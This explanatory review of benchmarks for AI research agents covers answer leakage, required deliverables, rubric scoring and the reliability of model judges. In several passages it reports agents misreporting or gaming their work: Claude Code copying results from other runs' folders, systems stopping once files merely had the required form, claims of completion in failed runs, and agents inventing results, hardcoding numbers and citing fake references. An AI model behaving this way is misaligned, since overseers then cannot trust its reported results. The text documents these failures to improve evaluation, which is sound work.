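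Some of the published results were easier to beat than the label "state of the art" suggests. On a task of working out what a pronoun refers to, the published result came from a 2020 method, and the agent beat it by training a newer model in the standard way. On a forecasting task, the published result came from a general model never trained on that dataset, while the agent trained its own model on it.

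The labels hidden from agents are also still public on Hugging Face. The task description names the source and agents have internet access, so an agent could in principle download the answers. A perfect result is one warning sign, and it is easy to spot because the score formula gives it an infinite score. *AIRA_2* includes such a result on another pronoun task and notes that perfect results are usually due to unfair solutions.

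Lupidi and colleagues call their tasks uncontaminated, meaning that the answers weren't in the models' training data, but this is doubtful for some tasks. One uses SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016 that researchers have discussed at length. A model is unlikely to reproduce thousands of the dataset's labels, but it may well have learned which methods work on it, and hiding the labels can't prevent that.

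### Removing the published method

If a task starts from a paper's code repository, the files may contain the answer. ResearchGym started with 1,387 papers from leading 2025 conferences, used a language model and filters to narrow them to 90, and picked five by hand. It removed each paper's method from its repository, then temporarily put it back to check that it still produced roughly the published scores. People also checked the materials for remaining hints.

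The agents could still search the web, so the developers blocked 160 addresses, including preprints, mirror sites and authors' pages. They also filtered search results by date. The cutoff is October 2024 in the main text of *ResearchGym* but 31 December 2024 in the appendix. Two of the five papers had appeared as preprints in October 2024, so under the later cutoff only the blocklist would have kept agents from finding them, and it would have missed any copy or discussion at an unlisted address.

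ResearchGym's own agent, running on GPT-5, beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the subtasks on average. In the successful run, on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, the agent beat the withheld method on one metric, by 0.589 to 0.463. On the other it scored 0.525, below even the baseline's 0.573, but relative to the published scores it was still about 7% higher on average. The agent's method differed from the one in the paper, which is some evidence that it hadn't found or remembered the answer.

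The developers also tested how much an agent would gain from a short description of the withheld method, without code or settings. On the materials task, the hinted run reached 83% of the published result, compared with 49% for the best run without a hint. On three other tasks, the hinted run scored lower than the best ordinary run. In the reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the idea, but its program never generated any of the data the method needed. The comparison is rough because there were so few runs, but it suggests that these agents often failed at implementation. An agent that programs better would probably gain more from the same leaked description.

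Agents can also get answers from previous runs. In an early test, Claude Code couldn't generate some of the data it needed, so it searched the disk, found folders left by other runs and copied their results. The developers separated the workspaces before the final runs. Another agent then checked the logs and files for cheating. This check can catch copied files, but not an idea that a model learned in training.

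### Hiding the finding

FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, hides each paper's conclusion and experimental design from the agent. Its 30 core tasks come from published studies of how language models behave, and another ten cover computer vision and neural networks. For each paper, a language model produces a tree that leads from the broad research question to individual experiments. The developers pick an experiment behind one of the main figures or tables, then give the agent the question one level above it, along with the data and evaluation criteria.

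In one task, taken from the paper *Lost in the Middle*, the agent has to find out how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. Even this question reveals part of the answer, because it implies that position matters.

To score the agent's conclusion, a language model divides it and the published finding into separate claims and compares them. Precision, $P$, is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall, $R$, is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The score is

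$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

multiplied by 100. In tests mainly from August 2025, Claude Code averaged 46.7 with Claude Sonnet 4, and Codex averaged 41.9 with GPT-5. Results varied a lot between runs of the same task.

The agents often failed to design a proper control. A study of racial bias in medical predictions had removed every indication of race from patients' notes and then added back a single label, so that only the label differed between versions. All the agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race, and two of them scored zero. If they had found or remembered the study's method, they would probably have used it.

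Wang and colleagues let agents search the web. They found no attempts in the agents' logs to look up the original papers, but a different agent might try. They also say that blocking websites is technically infeasible for proprietary agents. However, ResearchGym's developers managed to block individual web addresses in Claude Code, though they couldn't filter its searches by date.

To test for memorisation, Wang and colleagues compared papers published before and after each model's knowledge cut-off, the approximate date when its training data end. They did this separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, because older papers might be easier. The table gives average $F_1$ scores for the OpenHands agent, with the number of tasks in brackets.

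| Difficulty | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

If memory helped a lot, the scores in the "before" columns should be consistently higher, and they aren't. But some of the averages come from only one or two tasks, so a moderate effect could easily be missed, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

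They also argue that memory is of limited use in the task, because an agent still has to write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. But the score depends on the final conclusion, so an agent that remembered the result of *Lost in the Middle* could report it whatever its own experiment showed. The best score on that task was 91.7, among the highest in the benchmark. That score could reflect either memory or competence, because the experiment is also one of the more straightforward ones.

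### Cut-off dates and network access

The most direct defence against memorisation is to use papers that appeared after a model's training data ended. ResearchGym chose its papers with GPT-5's cut-off of 30 September 2024 in mind. This protection weakens as new models come out. ResearchGym also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex on the same papers, and GPT-5's cut-off doesn't show whether those models had seen them in training.

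ARAC-Bench uses 200 papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and limits literature searches to work from before mid-2025. Cui and colleagues also remove key clues from the background text that a system receives at the proposal stage. They say the search limit makes it impossible for a model to retrieve the target papers directly. But a target paper posted as a preprint in early 2025 would fall within the limit. The limit also doesn't remove anything from the training data of Kimi, the backbone model that all the systems share.

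A search limit can also lower a system's score unfairly. Cui and colleagues score a system's literature review by how many of the target paper's references it finds. A paper accepted at ICLR 2026 may cite work from the second half of 2025, which the system cannot find.

ResearchClawBench's developers keep the target paper out of the supplied files, but that isn't enough if a system can look it up online. The strictest defence against web leaks is to turn off network access during experiments. Developers then have to supply all the data, software and pretrained models in advance. AIRS-Bench stores its data and a selection of models locally, though it leaves internet access on. Without a network, an agent can't install a missing package or read current documentation, so some failures will have little to do with research ability. Most agents still need a connection to their backbone model, so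 developers have to make sure the model's provider doesn't offer web search through it. Turning off the network also doesn't remove any answers the backbone model memorised in training.

### Testing whether a task needs its data

Developers can find some leaks they missed by doing a control run, in which the system gets the same question and background information but not the dataset. If it does about as well without the dataset, its original score is poor evidence that it can analyse data.

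In a control that withheld the data, Llama 3 scored 11.5 on DiscoveryBench, nearly the same as its 12.1 with the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question and the description of the data contributed to the score. A system might, for example, guess a relationship from the variable names or remember it from a paper, and the control can't distinguish between these.

Such a small difference also doesn't prove that the data are useless. Both scores were low, and Llama 3 may have been too weak at data analysis to benefit from the data. A stronger model might do much better with them, or guess better without them, so developers should repeat the control with each new generation of models. They could also change the data so that the published finding no longer holds, since a system that still reports that finding isn't relying on the data.

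## What must a system hand in?

A system that has memorised a published finding can report it without analysing any data. If it hands in only the conclusion, an evaluator can't tell whether it did the analysis. This is one reason many benchmarks require several deliverables, the files a system must submit for scoring.

### What each deliverable can show

The simplest submission is a file of predictions, such as one label for each test example. Almost any system can produce one, and a program can measure its accuracy against the hidden answers in seconds. But the file doesn't show whether the system copied a public solution or tried a hundred models and kept the one that happened to score best. It also contains no explanation of why a method works, which is often the research question.

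Code lets an evaluator see what the system did and repeat it, but code that runs may still carry out a poor analysis. BLADE, a benchmark of open-ended data analysis, compares an agent's choices of variables, data transformations and statistical models with choices that experts consider defensible. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's analysis can run and still cover few of those choices. An evaluator who only reads the code also can't be sure that the system ran it, or that this version produced the reported numbers.

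Execution logs can fill that gap. They record commands, output, errors and running times, and can show how many attempts came before the reported one. A log is hard to fake if the benchmark's software records it, but a system that writes its own log can make it up like any other text. Errors in a log don't necessarily mean the work was poor. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found at least one tool error in 94.2% of successful Claude Code runs, compared with 80.7% of failed ones.

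A metrics file lists results in a format that a program can read, often JSON (text with named fields). *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes SUPER-Expert, in which agents get code from a research repository running and return its results. A program then checks whether these exactly match an expert's results, which works because everyone runs the same code. Open-ended research has no expected value to match, so the file contains only the system's own claims about its results. It can leave out failed runs or present a validation score as a test score.

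Figures can show what an average hides, such as a single outlier that produces the whole effect. But a system can draw a convincing curve from invented numbers or choose an axis that exaggerates a small difference, so an evaluator needs the data behind each figure.

An analysis report adds the system's interpretation of its results, including how certain the system is and what could be wrong. A full paper adds a literature review and a longer argument, in a format human reviewers are used to judging. It is also the easiest deliverable to mistake for finished research. CycleResearcher invents the results in its papers, and some agents in MLR-Bench also invented results.

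### How to specify the files

A specification of deliverables, sometimes called an output contract, must be exact enough for a program to find and read every file. This is easy to get wrong. One of AstaBench's end-to-end tasks requires JSON output in "exactly the format described below". The instructions name a field `artifacts`, but the template beneath them calls it `artifact` and labels a list as a string. A scoring program that accepted only one name would reject systems that used the other.

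The system also has to receive the format instructions. CORE-Bench's developers put theirs in a standard prompt in the benchmark's code and didn't mention it in their paper, so Bragg and colleagues include the prompt in every CORE-Bench task they run.

Some systems can't produce the required format. On AstaBench's literature questions, some agents could return only plain text, and others gave much worse answers when they had to return structured output. Bragg and colleagues let these agents write plain text and had another language model convert it. This makes a comparison possible, though the second model could introduce errors. Su and colleagues had to leave one scaffold, Frontier Agent, out of the part of their study that assessed how agents worked, because its runs had no logs in the structured format they needed.

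A metrics file must identify the data each number refers to and the method that produced it, because an accuracy of 0.81 means little without that information. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that follows a research project through seven stages. For each experimental result, the system must record the raw value, the metric, the part of the data, the method used for comparison and the location of the result file.

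The contract should also set the number of random seeds, the starting values that determine chance elements of an experiment such as a model's initial weights. If two methods each vary by $s$ points (one standard deviation) from seed to seed, and the system runs both with $k$ seeds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

With $s = 1$ and three seeds, this is about 0.8 points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck. With ten seeds it falls to about 0.45. The system should hand in the result for every seed, since otherwise it could run ten and average the best three. If a seed determines how a program divides the data, developers should fix that seed so that all systems train and test on the same examples.

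For each hypothesis, the system should give a verdict and name the evidence for it. The possible verdicts should include "inconclusive" and "not tested" as well as "supported" and "refuted", because a system without those options can only leave the field empty or make something up. In ResearchFlow-Eval, a system logs its attempts at each claim. It can report a failure and its diagnosis, reopen a claim it had treated as established, or record that it ran out of budget. The log's software numbers and links the entries so that nobody can rewrite earlier ones unnoticed, and a program outside the workspace timestamps them.

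A system can meet the formal requirements of even a precise contract without doing much research. In pilot runs, Jiang and colleagues found that systems stopped after using about 1% of their time budget, once the files had the required form. The researchers then told systems to keep revising an unmet claim until it met its criterion or they had used 90% of the budget. This helped only partly, and in a later scored run, Codex with GPT-5.5 still stopped after 0.3 hours of its 72-hour budget.

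A contract for the COMPAS fairness task in FML-bench could look like this. The file names and checks are hypothetical.

| File | Required contents | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| `predictions.csv` | Test case, method, seed and prediction | No missing cases |
| `metrics.json` | Accuracy and gap in error rates for each method and seed | Values match the predictions |
| `code/` | Scripts and a list of software versions | Runs in a clean environment |
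| `run.log` | Commands, times and errors, recorded by the benchmark | Contains a run for every reported result |
| `claims.json` | Supported, refuted, inconclusive or not tested, with evidence | Every hypothesis has a verdict |
| `report.md` | Method, results and limitations | Numbers match `metrics.json` |
| `status.json` | Complete, partial or failed, last stage reached, and reason | Present even after a crash |

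AIDE could supply the predictions and code with little change, and a small conversion program could produce the metrics file. AIDE would need new components to produce the claims and the report, so benchmark designers who include it have to decide whether to require those two items.

### AstaBench's end-to-end tasks

AstaBench has two sets of end-to-end tasks, E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard, each with 40 test tasks in AI and language processing. To create the first set, Bragg and colleagues had a program combine pairs of highly cited papers into research ideas, and experts discarded or repaired the infeasible ones. The program was the idea generator from CodeScientist, which may have an advantage because it was also one of the systems they later tested. Ideas for the harder set came from a different generator, and the researchers skipped the step of simplifying them.

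Each task gives the system a research question and most of the plan. One task concerns a model that recognises emotions in a conversation by linking each utterance to earlier ones. The system has to:

1. prepare 20 conversations from a named dataset;
2. add links between utterances with similar content;
3. train the extended model;
4. compare it with the original model and with a version that links all nearby utterances;
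5. analyse the new links and which conversations benefit from them.

The task sets the similarity threshold at 0.8 and allows at most three new links per utterance. Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that tasks this detailed only weakly test whether a system can come up with ideas and plans.

A submission consists of a report, the code, a step-by-step trace and other outputs, such as datasets and results. Each task has its own rubric, which lists the steps the system needed to carry out. A judge model checks each step against the report, the code and the outputs separately, so it can detect when a report describes an experiment that isn't in the code. This evidence is limited because the system may submit a summary of its trace, and it shows only a part of large outputs, which it selects itself.

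Bragg and colleagues also tested a control system called Faker, which runs no experiments.

| System | E2E-Bench: average step score | E2E-Bench: all steps done | Hard: average step score | Hard: all steps done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda (Claude Sonnet 4) | 70.5 | 0% | 68.2 | 3% |
| Asta CodeScientist (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 65.3 | 5% | 64.5 | 3% |
| Faker (GPT-4.1) | 39.2 | 0% | 25.4 | 0% |

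Faker, the control, got more than half of Panda's score on E2E-Bench and cost about 3 cents a task, compared with $10.64 for Panda. It also scored higher than a simple tool loop with GPT-5, which could run experiments but scored 30.0. A language model can write plausible code and results for many steps, and a judge that only reads the files may not notice that nothing ran. A score of 40 on E2E-Bench is therefore no evidence that a system did any research.

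### Steps completed and tasks completed

Even the best systems in the table almost never completed a whole task. With 40 tasks in each set, 5% is two tasks and 3% is one. These rates are compatible with step scores of around 70 because a task has many steps, typically 10 to 15. As with the stages of a project, the chances multiply: a system that completes each of $n$ independent steps with probability $p$ completes them all with probability $p^n$. For ten steps at 90%,

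$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

Such a system would complete 90% of the steps on average but only 35% of the tasks. At 70% per step, it would finish about 3% of the tasks, close to AstaBench's results. Small improvements in reliability can also make a large difference, since going from 90% to 95% per step would raise the share of finished tasks from 35% to 60%.

Steps in real research are rarely independent, so the average step score alone barely constrains the completion rate. Suppose a system attempts ten tasks of ten steps each. It averages 90% whether it misses one step in every task and finishes none, or fails every step of one task and finishes the other nine. A benchmark should report both the average and the completion rate, preferably with a list of the steps that systems most often miss. All-or-nothing scoring, however, penalizes a missing axis label as much as a missing control experiment.

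### FrontierChallenge: every file has to be right

FrontierChallenge uses the all-or-nothing measure as its main result. Su and colleagues, at the AI developer Apodex, collected 300 scientific workflows, released 97 and kept the rest private. Each task supplies the question, data and software, and lists the files to hand in. The system doesn't have to choose a research problem, so the benchmark mainly tests whether it can carry out a specified analysis and hand in every required file.

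In one task, a system receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. The images show a control group and an experimental group at three time points, with three replicates each. The system has to measure the open area in every image, calculate how far the cells have moved after 12 and 24 hours, and test whether the groups differ. It must hand in a script, a table with a row for each image, a table of group statistics, two labelled plots and a report on the method.

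A grading program for each task checks the files, formats, numbers, figures and code, and whether the deliverables agree with one another. For criteria that need judgement, it calls GPT-5.6 Sol three times and averages the scores. A system passes a task if its total score is at least 99.9 out of 100.

Su and colleagues tested 12 models from mid-2026 in 13 combinations with three scaffolds. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but pass rates ranged only from 3.1% to 20.6%. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Grok 4.6 each passed 20 of the 97 tasks, the most of any combination. The gap between scores and pass rates was much larger in some fields than in others. The table gives the best result in each column for each field, so the two results for a field may come from different systems.

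| Field | Tasks | Highest average score | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

Some of the gap may come from the grading. If the judge takes one point off in only one of its three grading runs, the average falls to 99.67 and the task fails. The judge found shortcomings in 97% of failed submissions in materials characterisation but only 43% of failed submissions in quantum chemistry, where pass rates were much higher. This pattern would also appear if systems were worse at the parts that need judgement, such as figures and reports. The zero in electrochemistry is based on six tasks, and it would result if each task had one criterion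 that no system could meet.

The systems' final messages were poor evidence of success. Of 849 failed runs in Claude Code, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message containing words that suggested the task was complete, compared with 90.1% of passing runs. Evaluators therefore have to inspect the files themselves, and a status file like the one in the COMPAS example is useful mainly when it reports failure.

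### ResearchFlow-Eval: from claims to evidence

ResearchFlow-Eval starts earlier in the research process, with a brief that describes a problem and a core idea. The system must hand in a literature review, a list of claims with success criteria, a method specification, an experiment plan, code and results, a conclusion on each claim, and a paper. Because the system hands in work at each stage, an evaluator can see where a project went wrong.

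Jiang and colleagues built their main task from a paper on decoding movement from brain recordings. The decoder has to work across recording sessions in which the electrodes pick up different cells. They divided the paper's contribution into ten claims, four about the method and six about experimental results, and set a criterion for each. For instance, changing the order of the recorded units may alter the decoder's output by at most $10^{-5}$. The decoder must also beat every listed baseline on data from two monkeys and one person. Four other claims depend on that result, so one failed experiment can undermine five of the ten claims.

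Nine systems each attempted the task twice, and two judge models scored each run. The systems averaged 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning but 42.2 for carrying out the experiments. Within the experimental stage, they averaged 56.8 for building the components and 26.8 for the quality of the results, so writing the code was evidently easier than getting it to produce the required evidence.

Few claims met their criteria. In the first set of runs, the judges Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra accepted 14 and five of the 90 claims, respectively, a large disagreement given that the criteria were explicit. When GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were the research agents, each reported success on eight claims, but Claude Opus 5 accepted only three of Sol's and four of Astra's. Some of this gap may arise because systems in end-to-end runs wrote their own success criteria and couldn't see the judges' criteria.

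More attempts rarely helped. GPT-5.6 Sol tried six times to improve the decoder on data from one monkey and raised the decoder's $R^2$, a measure of how well it predicts movement, from 0.49 to 0.54. The decoder still didn't meet the criterion of beating every baseline on all three subjects.

To find out how much earlier mistakes lowered later scores, Jiang and colleagues also ran each stage separately, replacing the system's own earlier deliverables with versions based on the published paper. Scores for the experimental stage rose by 19.5 points for Codex with GPT-5.5, 31.4 for Claude Code and 18.9 for Kimi Code. Better plans probably explain part of the improvement. But the replacement files also contained the ten required claims and their criteria, so the systems now had a list of what the judges would look for.

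## How are deliverables turned into a score, and can the judge be trusted?

Benchmark developers have three main ways to score deliverables. They can measure a result and place it on a common scale, check the files against a weighted rubric, or review the paper as a conference would. A program can measure accuracy, but a rubric or a review needs a judge, and different judges can give very different results. In ResearchFlow-Eval, one model judge accepted 14 of 90 claims and another accepted five.

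### Measured results on a common scale

The seven competitions in MLRC-Bench use different metrics, so an average of the raw results would mean nothing. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, set the baseline's result at 0 and the best human competitor's at 100:

$$s' = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Suppose the baseline's accuracy is 60% and the best human solution's is 80%. An agent that reaches 65% gets

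$$100 \times \frac{65-60}{80-60} = 25,$$

and one that reaches 55% gets −25, because its changes made the baseline worse.

Negative scores were common. Each of the five models the developers compared in the same scaffold scored below the baseline on two of the seven tasks. Gemini had the best average, 9.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best or joint-best score on four tasks but averaged −5.2, because it scored −94.7 on machine unlearning, where a method has to make a model forget part of its training data without losing the rest. Without that task, Claude would average 9.7 and Gemini 9.9. Developers could count every negative score as zero, but a method that did worse than the baseline would then score the same as one that matched it.

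Scores also depend on how the two ends of the scale are chosen. In a task on finding hidden triggers in language models, the baseline did little better than guessing, so large gains were easy. If the best human solution barely beats the baseline, the formula divides by the small gap between them and turns tiny differences in results into large differences in score. AIRS-Bench avoids negative scores by starting its scale at the worst result from any agent, but adding an even worse agent then raises the score of every other agent still below the published result.

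Researchers can also check a model judge's ratings against measured results. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues had o1 rate the agents' solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including innovativeness. The rank correlation between innovativeness and measured effectiveness was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. A high innovativeness rating is therefore no evidence that a method works. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove o1 misjudged innovativeness, since an innovative idea can fail.

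### Rubric trees

A single measurement isn't enough for a task with hundreds of parts, such as replicating a whole paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rubric tree to grade agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The top of each tree is a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. Branches divide it into smaller requirements, down to "leaves" that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Writing each tree took several weeks and the help of one of the replicated paper's authors.

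A judge gives each leaf 0 or 1. Every node $v$ above the leaves gets the weighted average of its children,

$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\,S(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c},$$

where $c$ runs over the children of $v$ and $w_c$ is the weight of each. Suppose a rubric has three branches: preparing the data (weight 1), implementing the method (weight 3) and reproducing the main result (weight 2). An agent passes all the data leaves, two of three equally weighted method leaves and none of the result leaves. Its score is

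$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \times 0}{1+3+2} = 0.5.$$

PaperBench weights requirements by importance. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes 150 reproduction tasks weighted by difficulty (1 for easy, 2 for medium and 3 for hard), with half credit for partly meeting a requirement. The choice can change a score considerably. An agent that completes three easy and three medium tasks but none of four hard ones has done 60% of the tasks but earns only 9 of 21 weighted points, or 43%. Difficulty weights are better at separating strong agents from weak ones, since most agents manage the easy set-up work, but importance weights better reflect how much of the paper an agent has replicated.

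PaperBench has three types of leaf. The judge assesses whether the code looks correct for code leaves, whether it ran for execution leaves, and whether the outcome agrees with the paper for result leaves. Before grading, the developers run the agent's script on a fresh machine, and the judge grades results using the files and log from that run. An agent therefore gets no credit for leaving a prewritten table of results in its folder. A script that prints invented numbers might still pass a result leaf, because the judge doesn't see the source code when grading those leaves, but it should fail the code leaves.

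The total score can be misleading because a submission can earn much of it without reproducing the paper's results. In the main 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% overall, but 35.4% on code, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results. People who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning also tried to replicate some of the papers. On three of them, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% overall after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1, but these human attempts scored only 8.9% on results.

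*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) still cites this comparison with humans and mentions no later results. High scores from newer models would also be harder to interpret because the benchmark's papers date from 2024 and most have public code. Starace and colleagues warned that future models might learn the solutions in training.

A similar benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), covers several disciplines and has results for newer models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score on its 93 tasks, 59.1%, but scored above 90% on only 13 of them. Average scores across models ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84% for computational materials science.

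### Testing PaperBench's judge

PaperBench's judge is a language model that receives the paper, one leaf and the most relevant files. To test it, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the judge's decisions with their own. The table gives $F_1$, the same combination of precision and recall that FIRE-Bench uses.

| Judge | $F_1$ | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
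| Random decisions | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The developers chose o3-mini, which was nearly as accurate as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. It was much better at checking results (0.94) than at checking execution (0.82) or code (0.72), probably because comparing two numbers is easier than finding a mistake in a program. A cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, uses only the code leaves, where the judge is weakest. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48.

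A judge's errors can also shrink the differences between systems. Suppose a judge passes 83% of the leaves that deserve it and wrongly passes 17% of the others. If the true score is $p$, the expected score is

$$0.83p + 0.17(1-p) = 0.17 + 0.66p.$$

If the judge were wrong 17% of the time on passes and failures alike, a perfect replication would score 83%, a worthless one would score 17%, and a true difference of ten points would shrink to 6.6. The real judge's errors can't be this uniform, because the weakest agent in the main test scored only 2.6%. The judge must be quite accurate when there is almost nothing to grade. Its accuracy on the partial replications in the test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would grade a nearly complete one.

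### ResearchArena: judging only the paper

Reviewing the finished manuscript requires no rubric for each task and can be done for any system that writes papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a review misses. Their benchmark, ResearchArena, covers 13 computer science subjects, from compiler optimisation to privacy. They compared three coding agents, each running its developer's own model: Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex and K2.5 in Kimi Code. For each subject, an agent received short general guidelines and had to find an idea, run experiments, write a paper and revise its own work. With three attempts per subject, the agents produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

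The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, then scored the manuscripts on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10 without seeing any code or logs. It also scored 102 papers by FARS and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. The weighted average in the table reflects ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%. The reviewer gives no verdict, so the researchers read each review and decided whether it amounted to recommending acceptance.

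| Papers | Number | Average score | Recommended for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
| ICLR, weighted average | 200 | 5.42 | 60% |
| ICLR, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

Claude Code's papers score as well, on average, as the typical human submission. But the automated reviewer barely separates good human papers from bad ones. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. If the automated scores are roughly normally distributed, their spread implies that a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. The comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted.

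A benchmark that reports only average scores can also hide differences in how often reviews recommend papers. Claude Code's papers and the human submissions have almost the same average score, but the reviews recommend 41% of one group and 60% of the other.

### ResearchArena: adding code and logs

Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. They were told to compare the numbers in the paper with the results file and to look up the references. Average scores fell from 5.45 to 4.60 for Claude Code, from 4.93 to 4.51 for Codex and from 4.24 to 3.38 for Kimi Code. This cut Claude Code's lead over Codex from 0.52 to 0.09.

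The size of the drop depends on the reviewers as well as the extra files. As reviewers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, all three agents would have scored higher than they did when reviewers saw only the manuscript. There is no human score to compare with 4.60, because nobody reviewed the ICLR papers in this way. The narrower gap between Claude Code's and Codex's papers is better evidence that the files mattered, because the same three reviewers scored both.

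Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between reviewers to general strictness rather than to reviewers favouring their own work. Kimi Code gave its own papers lower scores than it gave the others'. But Codex was the only reviewer to rank Codex's papers first, giving them an average of 3.9 and Claude Code's 2.9. It may have preferred its own style, or it may have been right to penalise the integrity problems in the other papers.

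Two of the researchers also inspected each paper together with its files. They found problems at very different rates:

| Share of papers with this problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few or too limited experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments that differ from the plan or paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

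In a paper on adapting image models, Kimi Code wrote the benchmark results into the program in advance and added random variation around them. The paper also discusses analyses with no code or log. Codex avoided most such problems, partly by attempting less. Many of its papers are small pilot studies, sometimes with a single model and dataset, and these rarely provide enough evidence for a strong conclusion. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. When Codex repeated eight of the subjects on faster processors, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26.

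Giving a model judge the files doesn't guarantee that it will use them well. One of Claude Code's papers claims to test compiler settings on 87 programs, but the files support only 20. The three reviewers with access to those files still gave the paper an average score of 5.33, well above Claude Code's overall average.

### How to calibrate a judge

To calibrate a judge, developers compare its decisions with more reliable ones about the same property. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe ReviewEval, a system for assessing peer reviews. Its developers asked five experts which reviews they preferred, but those preferences can't validate ReviewEval's separate check of whether a review is factually correct. The Stanford reviewer has a similar problem when a benchmark applies it to AI-written papers, because its scale comes from a conference where reviewers can usually assume that the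 authors ran their experiments.

Agreement on average scores doesn't show that a judge is reliable on individual papers, because its mistakes can cancel out and still leave the systems ranked correctly. Small samples can also hide disagreement. MLR-Bench compared its model judge with ten experts and found no significant difference between human–model and human–human disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't establish that the two are equivalent.

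Planted errors test whether a judge notices specific faults. FLAWS contains 713 paper-error pairs, in which the inserted error undermines one of the paper's claims. People confirmed 57 of 58 sampled errors. To test a judge of AI scientists, a developer could change a number in the report so that it no longer matches the log, or delete a control experiment from the code. The test also needs unaltered submissions, because a judge that objects to everything would find every planted error.

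Artificial errors may be easier to spot than real ones. CiteAudit tests systems that look for false references. One system's precision fell from 0.947 on generated examples to 0.749 on real ones, where about a quarter of its alarms were false. Another test set, SPOT, uses 91 errors in published papers that their authors have acknowledged. But real papers can also contain unlisted errors, and an expert found that one "false alarm" on SPOT was a real mistake in a unit.

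Repeating the judgement removes some random variation. If a judge has a constant bias $b$ and random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the average of $k$ independent judgements is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

If a judge has a bias of 5 points and a standard deviation of 6, averaging nine judgements instead of using one reduces the typical error from 7.8 points to 5.4. More judgements cannot reduce it below the 5-point bias.

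A second model can reveal mistakes, but agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right. The two judges in ResearchFlow-Eval could have agreed on up to 81 of the 90 claims, or 90%, simply because both rejected most of them. Judges who accepted 14 and five claims at random would agree about 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.900-0.806}{1-0.806} \approx 0.48,$$

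where $p_o$ is the observed agreement, here the highest possible, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Even a kappa of 1 would only show that the judges make the same decisions. Two models that learned from similar text may both accept the same convincing but invented result. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one of the judges must then be wrong.

### The case for model judges

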